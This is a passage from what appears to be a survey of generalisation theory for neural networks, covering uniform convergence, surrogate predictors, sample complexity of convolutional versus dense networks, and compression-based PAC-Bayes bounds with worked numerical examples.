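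Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work in deep learning when training uses regularisation such as weight decay. Leroux and colleagues nevertheless cite them for the much broader claim, described earlier, about all classes chosen independently of the data. The reason Leroux and colleagues give is that such classes contain networks that memorise noise. This is closer to the argument from random labels than to Nagarajan and Kolter's proof, in which every classifier in the reduced class has a small expected error.

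### Bounding a simpler predictor instead

In the linear example, setting the weights on the long part to zero gives a classifier with very few weights and a small error. A weight-count bound for this simpler classifier is informative if the short part has few dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter note that this does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises, and that it cannot give a uniform convergence bound for the original.

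Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond that uniform convergence can still explain part of the result. They compare the trained predictor f̂ with a surrogate q, which may depend on the training data and may be random. On average over samples, the gap of f̂ is the sum of three differences:

[L(f̂) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L̂(q)] + [L̂(q) − L̂(f̂)].

The middle difference is the surrogate's gap, which uniform convergence can bound if the surrogates form a small enough class. The other two differences compare f̂ with q, one on new data and one on the training data, and they need separate arguments. In the linear example, the classifier without the long part can serve as the surrogate. The two classifiers rarely disagree on new examples because the noise from the long part is rarely large enough to change the answer.

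Negrea and colleagues give an example in which a bit string's label depends on whether at most half of its bits are ones. Their classifier mislabels a string exactly when the string is not in the training set but its opposite, with every bit flipped, is. With 100 bits and 1,000 training strings, its error is practically zero. But flipping every bit of the training strings produces an equally likely sample on which the classifier is almost always wrong, so a two-sided uniform bound is close to 1.

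The surrogate is constructed by discarding the first k bits of each training string and averaging over all their possible values. On average, it has the same expected error as the original classifier, but it depends less on the exact training strings. For k = 25, the theorem bounds the average gap of the original classifier by about 0.0004. In general, k has to exceed log₂ n + ½ log₂ d by a growing amount, where 2d is the length of the strings, so discarding a small part of each string can be enough.

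Negrea and colleagues also study linear regression with more input features than examples. Their predictor has the smallest-norm weights that fit the noisy training data exactly. No class that contains this predictor with probability above 2/3 has a two-sided uniform bound that becomes small. The surrogate is the predictor the same procedure would give if the labels contained no noise. Under certain conditions on the spread of the input features, the surrogates have a uniform bound that vanishes as n grows. The loss from fitting the noise does not vanish, and they have to handle it separately.

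This approach needs a simple surrogate that we can show is close to the trained network on new data. In these examples, the structure of the problem suggests one. It is far less obvious what to remove from a convolutional network trained on photographs to get a surrogate, but a compressed copy of the network is one candidate.

### Bounds that are tight for every distribution

A bound can also depend on the network that training returns, for example through its norms, margins or distance from initialisation. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no such bound is tight in all situations. Their theorem covers every bound that depends only on the class, the training sample and the returned function, whether or not it comes from uniform convergence.

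Take a class with VC dimension v and a set of v inputs that it shatters. Let the inputs be equally likely, choose their labels at random, and draw a sample of n ≤ v/2 examples. Two training procedures could then return the same function h:

- One procedure always returns h, and h happens to be the true labelling. Its error is zero.
- The other picks a function at random from those that fit the sample. Its labels for unseen inputs are guesses, and at least half of the inputs are unseen, so its expected error is at least about 1/4.

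The sample and the function are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same value and must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that every such formula fails either for the procedures that return the true labelling or on about half of all combinations of a labelling and a procedure that fits the sample. A valid upper bound has to allow for the guesses, so it is loose when the function is right.

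The lower bound on the VC dimension implies that the theorem applies to some ReLU networks with more weights than examples. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem also covers many norm-based bounds, but acknowledge that this is debatable. One can argue that their definition of overparameterisation does not fit the cases of interest, or that a bound need not be tight for every distribution.

Knowing the training procedure helps only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a procedure learns certain functions well, we cannot always estimate its error from the sample. Their example uses parity functions, which check whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. If the sample has fewer examples than the input has bits, several parity functions may fit it. A procedure that is biased towards some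 of them makes no errors when the true function is one of those, but otherwise it may be wrong on half of all inputs, and the sample will not show this. For the procedures they consider, any method of estimating the error is off by at least 0.25 with a probability of at least 14% for some parity function.

Nagarajan and Kolter fix a distribution on which training works and show that one method of proof fails there, whereas Gastpar and colleagues allow any method but require the resulting bound to be accurate for all distributions. Neither result shows that a bound must be loose for an ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating, with each new bound, which distributions or training procedures it is meant for.

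Some recent bounds based on the distance from initialisation are informative for particular overparameterised networks. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study dense networks with one hidden layer. They multiply the distance that each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved by the absolute size of its outgoing weight, then sum over the hidden units. This sum, a path norm, is a factor in the main term of their bound, where the width appears only in a logarithm. They also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity for ReLU networks with one output, and describe their upper bound as tight up to a logarithmic factor.

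Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary classification tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST and aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. They report values below 1 even for highly overparameterised networks. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights for 13,007 training examples. W/n is more than 20,000 and its square root is about 144, so a weight count cannot give an informative bound here.

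This uniform bound for overparameterised networks is not vacuous, which contradicts the broad claim in Leroux and colleagues' survey, at least for shallow networks. It is still limited evidence about deep learning. The two tasks are easy, and random guessing has an error of 0.5 on them, so a bound just below 1 would guarantee little accuracy. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, which avoids the product of norms that makes norm-based bounds so large for deep convolutional networks.

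## Where a weight count gives an informative bound

A bound of order √(W/n) is informative when the count W is well below the number of examples n. This happens when a network is small, when its size grows more slowly than the sample, or when a trained network has a description much shorter than its list of weights.

### Estimating a single filter

Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed*, study a network so small that the weight count gives almost exactly the right answer. The network slides one filter with m weights along an input of d numbers, moving s places at a time, and sums the results, with no nonlinearity. The labels are the outputs of the same network with a true filter, plus noise of standard deviation σ, and least squares fits a filter to the sample.

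The error is the root-mean-square difference between the outputs of the fitted and the true network on new inputs. The error is at most of order σ√(m log d / n) once n exceeds m by logarithmic factors, and no method can guarantee an error below order σ√(m/n). Ignoring the logarithm, an accuracy of ε therefore requires about σ²m/ε² examples, whereas estimating an arbitrary linear function of d inputs requires about σ²d/ε². With d = 1,000 inputs, a filter of length m = 25, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the convolutional network requires about 2,500 examples and the linear function about 100,000.

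The proof of the upper bound has three steps:

1. The fitted filter's squared error on the sample is no larger than the true filter's. Let Δ be the difference between the two networks' outputs. Expanding the squares shows that the average of Δ² on the sample is at most twice the average of Δ times the noise.
2. Divide both sides by the root-mean-square size of Δ. The left side becomes the error itself, and the right side becomes twice the correlation between the noise and a difference of size 1.
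3. These rescaled differences have entropy of order m log(d/ε), which Dudley's integral turns into σ√(m log d / n).

The rescaling removes the size of the weights, so the bound contains no product of norms, even inside a logarithm. It also improves the rate. A bound of order √(m/n) on the gap in squared loss would limit the root-mean-square error only to order (m/n)^(1/4), and the example would then require a sample of 250,000.

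This network allows a simpler check because its output is a weighted sum of m features, each the sum of the inputs that one filter weight multiplies. Fitting it by least squares is therefore ordinary linear regression with m unknowns, and the expected mean squared error on the training inputs is exactly σ²m/n.

Covering numbers become useful when the network also learns a weight for each filter position, making the count about m + d/s. If the windows do not overlap, the upper bound scales with this count, which is 65 in the example. If they overlap, as with s = 5, the count is about 225, but the upper bound is no better than for an arbitrary function of all 1,000 inputs. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound that scales with the count whether or not the windows overlap.

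All of this assumes that a network of the same form generated the labels. The result concerns how hard it is to estimate the filter, not how well a single filter could classify photographs.

### Comparing convolutional and dense networks

The two bounds concern different sets of tasks, as Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, so the figures of 2,500 and 100,000 do not prove that a dense network needs more examples than a convolutional one on the same task. The larger figure is the number of examples needed to learn every linear function of d inputs, not just those that come from a filter. A wide enough dense network can also imitate any convolutional network, so an algorithm that searched the dense networks for a convolutional solution would need no more examples. A proof that dense networks do worse has to use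 some property of the training algorithm.

Li and colleagues use symmetry under rotation. Suppose gradient descent trains a dense network from normally distributed initial weights. If we rotate every training and test input, the first layer's weights rotate with them and the predictions keep the same distribution. The predictions can therefore depend on the inputs only through their lengths and the inner products between them.

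A simple task shows why this can require many training examples. Each input has d coordinates, all zero except one, which equals the label, +1 or −1. If a new input's nonzero coordinate was zero in every training input, its inner product with each of them is zero, whatever its label, so the dense network does no better than chance. After d/2 examples, at least half of the coordinates are still unseen, so the expected error is at least 25%. A convolutional network with a filter of length 1 that adds up its outputs only has to learn whether its weight should be positive, which takes one example.

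Their main result shows a larger gap between convolutional and dense networks. The inputs have d normally distributed coordinates, and the label says whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. A convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not depend on d, but a dense network needs at least order d². This lower bound also involves a kind of counting, but of tasks rather than weights. The rotated versions of the task form a family with d²/4 free parameters, or about 2.4 million for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, and the dense network has to learn every task in the family equally well.

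Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separate the effect of weight sharing from that of small windows. An input consists of P patches with q numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, and normally distributed noise covers the whole input. They compare a convolutional network, a locally connected network, which has a separate filter for each patch, and a dense network with P hidden units. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise variance:

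| Network | Filter weights | Examples needed | For P = 100, q = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | q | at most P + q | 125 |
| Locally connected | Pq | between Pq and P(P + q) | 2,500 to 12,500 |
| Dense | P²q | at least P²q | 250,000 |

The locally connected network has to learn P filters, and each filter learns from only the n/P examples in which the pattern appears in its patch. Since learning a pattern of q numbers takes about q examples, n must be at least about Pq. The dense network also has to learn where the patches are, so each of its P patterns could point in almost any direction in a space of Pq dimensions. This increases the number of examples it needs by another factor of P.

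The lower bounds equal the weight counts, but Lahoti and colleagues derive them from the symmetries of training, and the match for the dense network depends partly on giving it P hidden units. They derive their upper bounds by analysing two steps of gradient descent, and attribute the extra P in the convolutional bound to this analysis, since the pattern itself has only q unknowns. They also mention Wang and Wu's earlier comparison of the three kinds of network (2023), which did use covering numbers for its upper bounds.

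Norm-based upper bounds can fail to reflect any effect of weight sharing. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019) derives such bounds for convolutional and locally connected networks, and the two bounds have the same form up to logarithmic factors.

### Weight sharing during training

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) analyses the training process. Each input has P positions with D features at each, and a convolutional teacher network generates the labels. Convolutional and locally connected student networks train on a stream of examples, using each one once. Differential equations describe the average error exactly in the limit of large D.

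If the positions are uncorrelated, the two students follow the same error curve, but the locally connected one needs exactly P times as many examples to reach the same error. This is because each example contributes P gradient terms to the shared filter but only one to each separate filter. The locally connected student also has P times as many weights.

The weight count does not predict other results in the paper. A student whose filter spans more positions than the teacher's has more weights by a fixed factor, which suggests that the number of examples it needs should grow only by a fixed factor. In the numerical solutions, it needs order D log D examples instead of order D. The larger filter can hold the teacher's pattern in several places, and training stalls at a compromise between them. The stall ends only when the slight asymmetry of the random initial weights, of order 1/√D, has grown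 large enough, which takes a time of order log D.

Correlations between positions can reverse the advantage of weight sharing. With noisy labels and a small constant learning rate, both students keep a residual error. For six positions with a correlation of 0.5 and a teacher of unit strength, Mori and Weber's formulas give an error 3.2 times as large for the convolutional student as for the locally connected one. The convolutional student's mistakes at different positions tend to have the same sign and add up, whereas those of the separate filters are independent. With the best learning rate for each student and run length, the locally connected student does better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs.

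A weight count does not reflect learning rates or correlations in the data. It gives a number of examples sufficient for a method that finds the best-fitting network, but gradient descent may need more.

### Letting the network grow with the sample

A network with few weights can be estimated accurately but may be unable to represent the true function, so statisticians choose the number of weights based on the sample size n. Suppose the labels are f*(x) plus noise, where x consists of d numbers and f* is s-smooth, which for whole numbers s means roughly that it has s bounded derivatives. A suitable network with W weights can then approximate f* to within about W^(−s/d), so its squared approximation error is about W^(−2s/d).

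The other part of the error comes from using n examples to choose among the networks. For the squared loss, it is of order κ = (W log n)/n. It has no square root because the difference between the training losses of a network and f* fluctuates less the closer the network is to f*, much as in the relative-error bound earlier.

The total error is thus of order

W^(−2s/d) + (W log n)/n.

Leaving aside the logarithm, the two terms are equal when W^((2s+d)/d) = n. This gives

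W = n^(d/(2s+d)) and an error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

For a function of two variables with s = 2 and a million examples, the best size is about 100 weights, and the mean squared error is about 0.0001. Petersen and Zech do a similar calculation for general losses, using the square-root bound instead of κ. They get the same number of weights but a weaker guarantee, an excess loss of about 0.01.

Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a better rate for all s-smooth functions. Even this rate is very slow when d is large. With s = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times as many examples when d = 2, but 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many when d = 3,072, the number of values in a small colour photograph. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain how networks learn to classify images.

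### Rates for convolutional networks

*On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks* (Yang, Feng and Zhou, 2024) proves that least squares with convolutional networks achieves the optimal rate when the regression function is smooth. The proof combines an approximation theorem with a bound on the covering numbers, as in the calculation above. Many earlier results for convolutional networks fell short of the optimal rates already known for dense networks.

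Rates are much faster when the true function has more structure. An additive ridge function, for example, is a sum of functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also uses covering numbers to show that convolutional layers followed by one dense layer learn such functions at the optimal rate, and that the input dimension affects only the constant. Each component is a function of one variable, so the calculation above applies with d = 1. For s = 2, halving the error then takes about 2.4 times as many examples, regardless of the number of inputs.

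The weight-sharing networks in Kumar and Deb's 2026 paper, whose entropy bound counts only the free parameters, are another case where structure helps. The paper proves that the expected loss of the best-fitting network, measured relative to the best possible loss, is at most twice the smallest value in the class plus a constant times

(entropy + log(1/δ)) / n.

They apply this to sequences over an alphabet of A symbols, whose distribution is a product of factors that each involve at most r positions. Tables with at most A^r entries describe the factors, and the network reuses each entry wherever it occurs. The error is of order A^r/n, up to logarithms and powers of the sequence length ℓ. Without any assumption on the distribution, the best possible rate is A^ℓ/n. For three symbols, pairwise factors and length 32, A^r is 9 and A^ℓ is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

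The bound gives an informative rate, but its numerical value is too large to be informative, since the powers of the length alone contribute a factor of more than 10¹² in this example. In experiments with 8,192 training sequences of length 32, a convolutional network had a smaller error than a dense one on all three distributions tested. The largest difference was on a chain with interactions between neighbours, where the error was 0.0067 for the convolutional network and 0.056 for the dense one. With sequences of length 7 or 8, the dense network did better on two of the three distributions.

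The rates in this subsection and the previous one assume an empirical risk minimiser of prescribed size, meaning the network with the smallest training loss among all those with a given architecture. Gradient descent may not find this network. Choosing the best size also requires knowing how smooth the true function is, and for smooth functions the prescribed W is always below n. By contrast, the well-known ImageNet classifiers that Petersen and Zech compare all have more weights than the dataset's 1.2 million training images, and the largest has about a thousand times as many.

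*Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) obtains Stone's rate, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, for an overparameterised network. The proof also uses metric entropy, but with more weights than examples, (W log n)/n exceeds 1, so the entropy bound cannot simply be the weight count times a logarithm.

### Counting the bits in a compressed network

Engineers often compress a trained network by removing small weights and rounding the rest. If the compressed network is still accurate, its description can be short enough for a counting bound to be informative, even though the original was overparameterised.

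The compressed network depends on the training data, so it may seem that Hoeffding's inequality cannot apply to it. The solution is to fix the code before seeing the data:

1. Choose a format in which strings of bits describe networks and no valid string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−b) over all valid strings, where b is the length of the string, is at most 1.
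2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each string's network, with failure probability δ2^(−b). These probabilities add up to at most δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in the format then satisfies gap(h) ≤ √((b log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n), where b is the length of its description.

The bound holds for all networks at once, so we can train and compress in any way we like and then measure the length of the result. Only the format has to be independent of the data. Otherwise we could train a network first and then invent a format that describes it with a single bit.

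If compression left the MNIST network described earlier with 5,000 nonzero weights out of 4,203,522, each with one of 16 values, each remaining weight would take 4 bits for its value and about 11 more to record which weight it is. The whole description would have about 76,000 bits, and with 60,000 training images the gap would be at most 0.66. With only 500 nonzero weights, it would be at most 0.23.

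Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang introduced a version of this argument for deep networks in 2018. Suppose that K numbers, each taking one of r possible values, describe a compressed network whose outputs on the training images stay close to the original network's. The compressed network's error on new images then exceeds the original's margin loss on the training set by at most order √(K log r / n). This bound has the same form as the weight-count bounds, with K in place of W and log r in place of log B.

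*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined ordinary training with existing compression methods and obtained the first informative bounds for ImageNet networks of practical size. The bounds were far from tight. The paper estimates that a network with 90% training and 70% test accuracy would need an effective size of 30 KiB for a sharp bound, about a tenth of the size compression then achieved.

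By the formula above, a description of 30 KiB (245,760 bits) and 1.2 million images give a gap of at most 0.27. If the compressed network has a training error of 10%, its expected error is at most 37%, compared with an actual error of 30%. The full form of Chernoff's inequality, which takes the low training error into account, lowers the limit to about 33%. With 300 KiB, the two limits are 94% and 85%. Both are still informative, because guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%.

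### Compression and random labels

The random-label experiments ruled out informative bounds for any class that contains networks fitted to random labels. A bound based on description length avoids this problem because it can differ between networks in the same class. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and each description produces only one of them, so nearly all labellings require a description of about 166,000 bits or more. At that length the bound exceeds 1. A network that fits the real labels can have a much shorter description because those labels follow regularities in the images.

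*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) develops this idea. A PAC-Bayes bound uses two probability distributions over networks, a prior chosen before seeing the data and a second distribution chosen after training. It limits the average error under the second distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the prior replaces b log 2. If the prior gives each description a probability of 2^(−b) and the second distribution contains a single network, the divergence is exactly b log 2. Lotfi and colleagues found that networks trained on structured data are much more compressible than earlier work had shown. They obtained tighter bounds than before and concluded that compression alone can explain many of the ways in which networks generalise.

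*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, still describes these bounds as state of the art in tightness but disputes that they explain why networks generalise. Some of the tightness comes from accepting a large training error in the compressed network in exchange for a shorter description, although the original network often fits its training data almost perfectly. According to the paper, such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than why the original network generalises. The divergence also hardly changed with the number of training examples, n, so the complexity term fell mainly because the formula divides by n. The bound is still valid, and if the network has found a simple rule, its description should stay short as the data set grows. But the measured complexity gives little information about how the learning problem changes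 with more data.

The same paper reports better results for a PAC-Bayes bound based on the marginal likelihood, the probability that a network drawn from the prior produces the training labels. For a 50-layer residual network on two-class versions of three data sets, this bound was tight and ranked the data sets correctly.

### From the compressed network back to the original

A bound for the compressed network need not hold for the original. In an extreme case, the two networks could agree on every training image and disagree on every other image. The compressed network's bound would be unaffected, because its description and training error would not change, but the original would be wrong on every new image that the compressed network classified correctly.

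The two errors are related by

error of the original ≤ error of the compressed network + probability that they disagree on a new image.

We can estimate the last term, the probability that the two networks disagree, from new images, which need no labels. Agreement on the training images is not enough, because both networks depend on those images. If the networks disagree on 5% of 10,000 new images, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of disagreement is at most about 6.5%, with 99% confidence. Adding this to the compression bound gives a bound on the original network's error.
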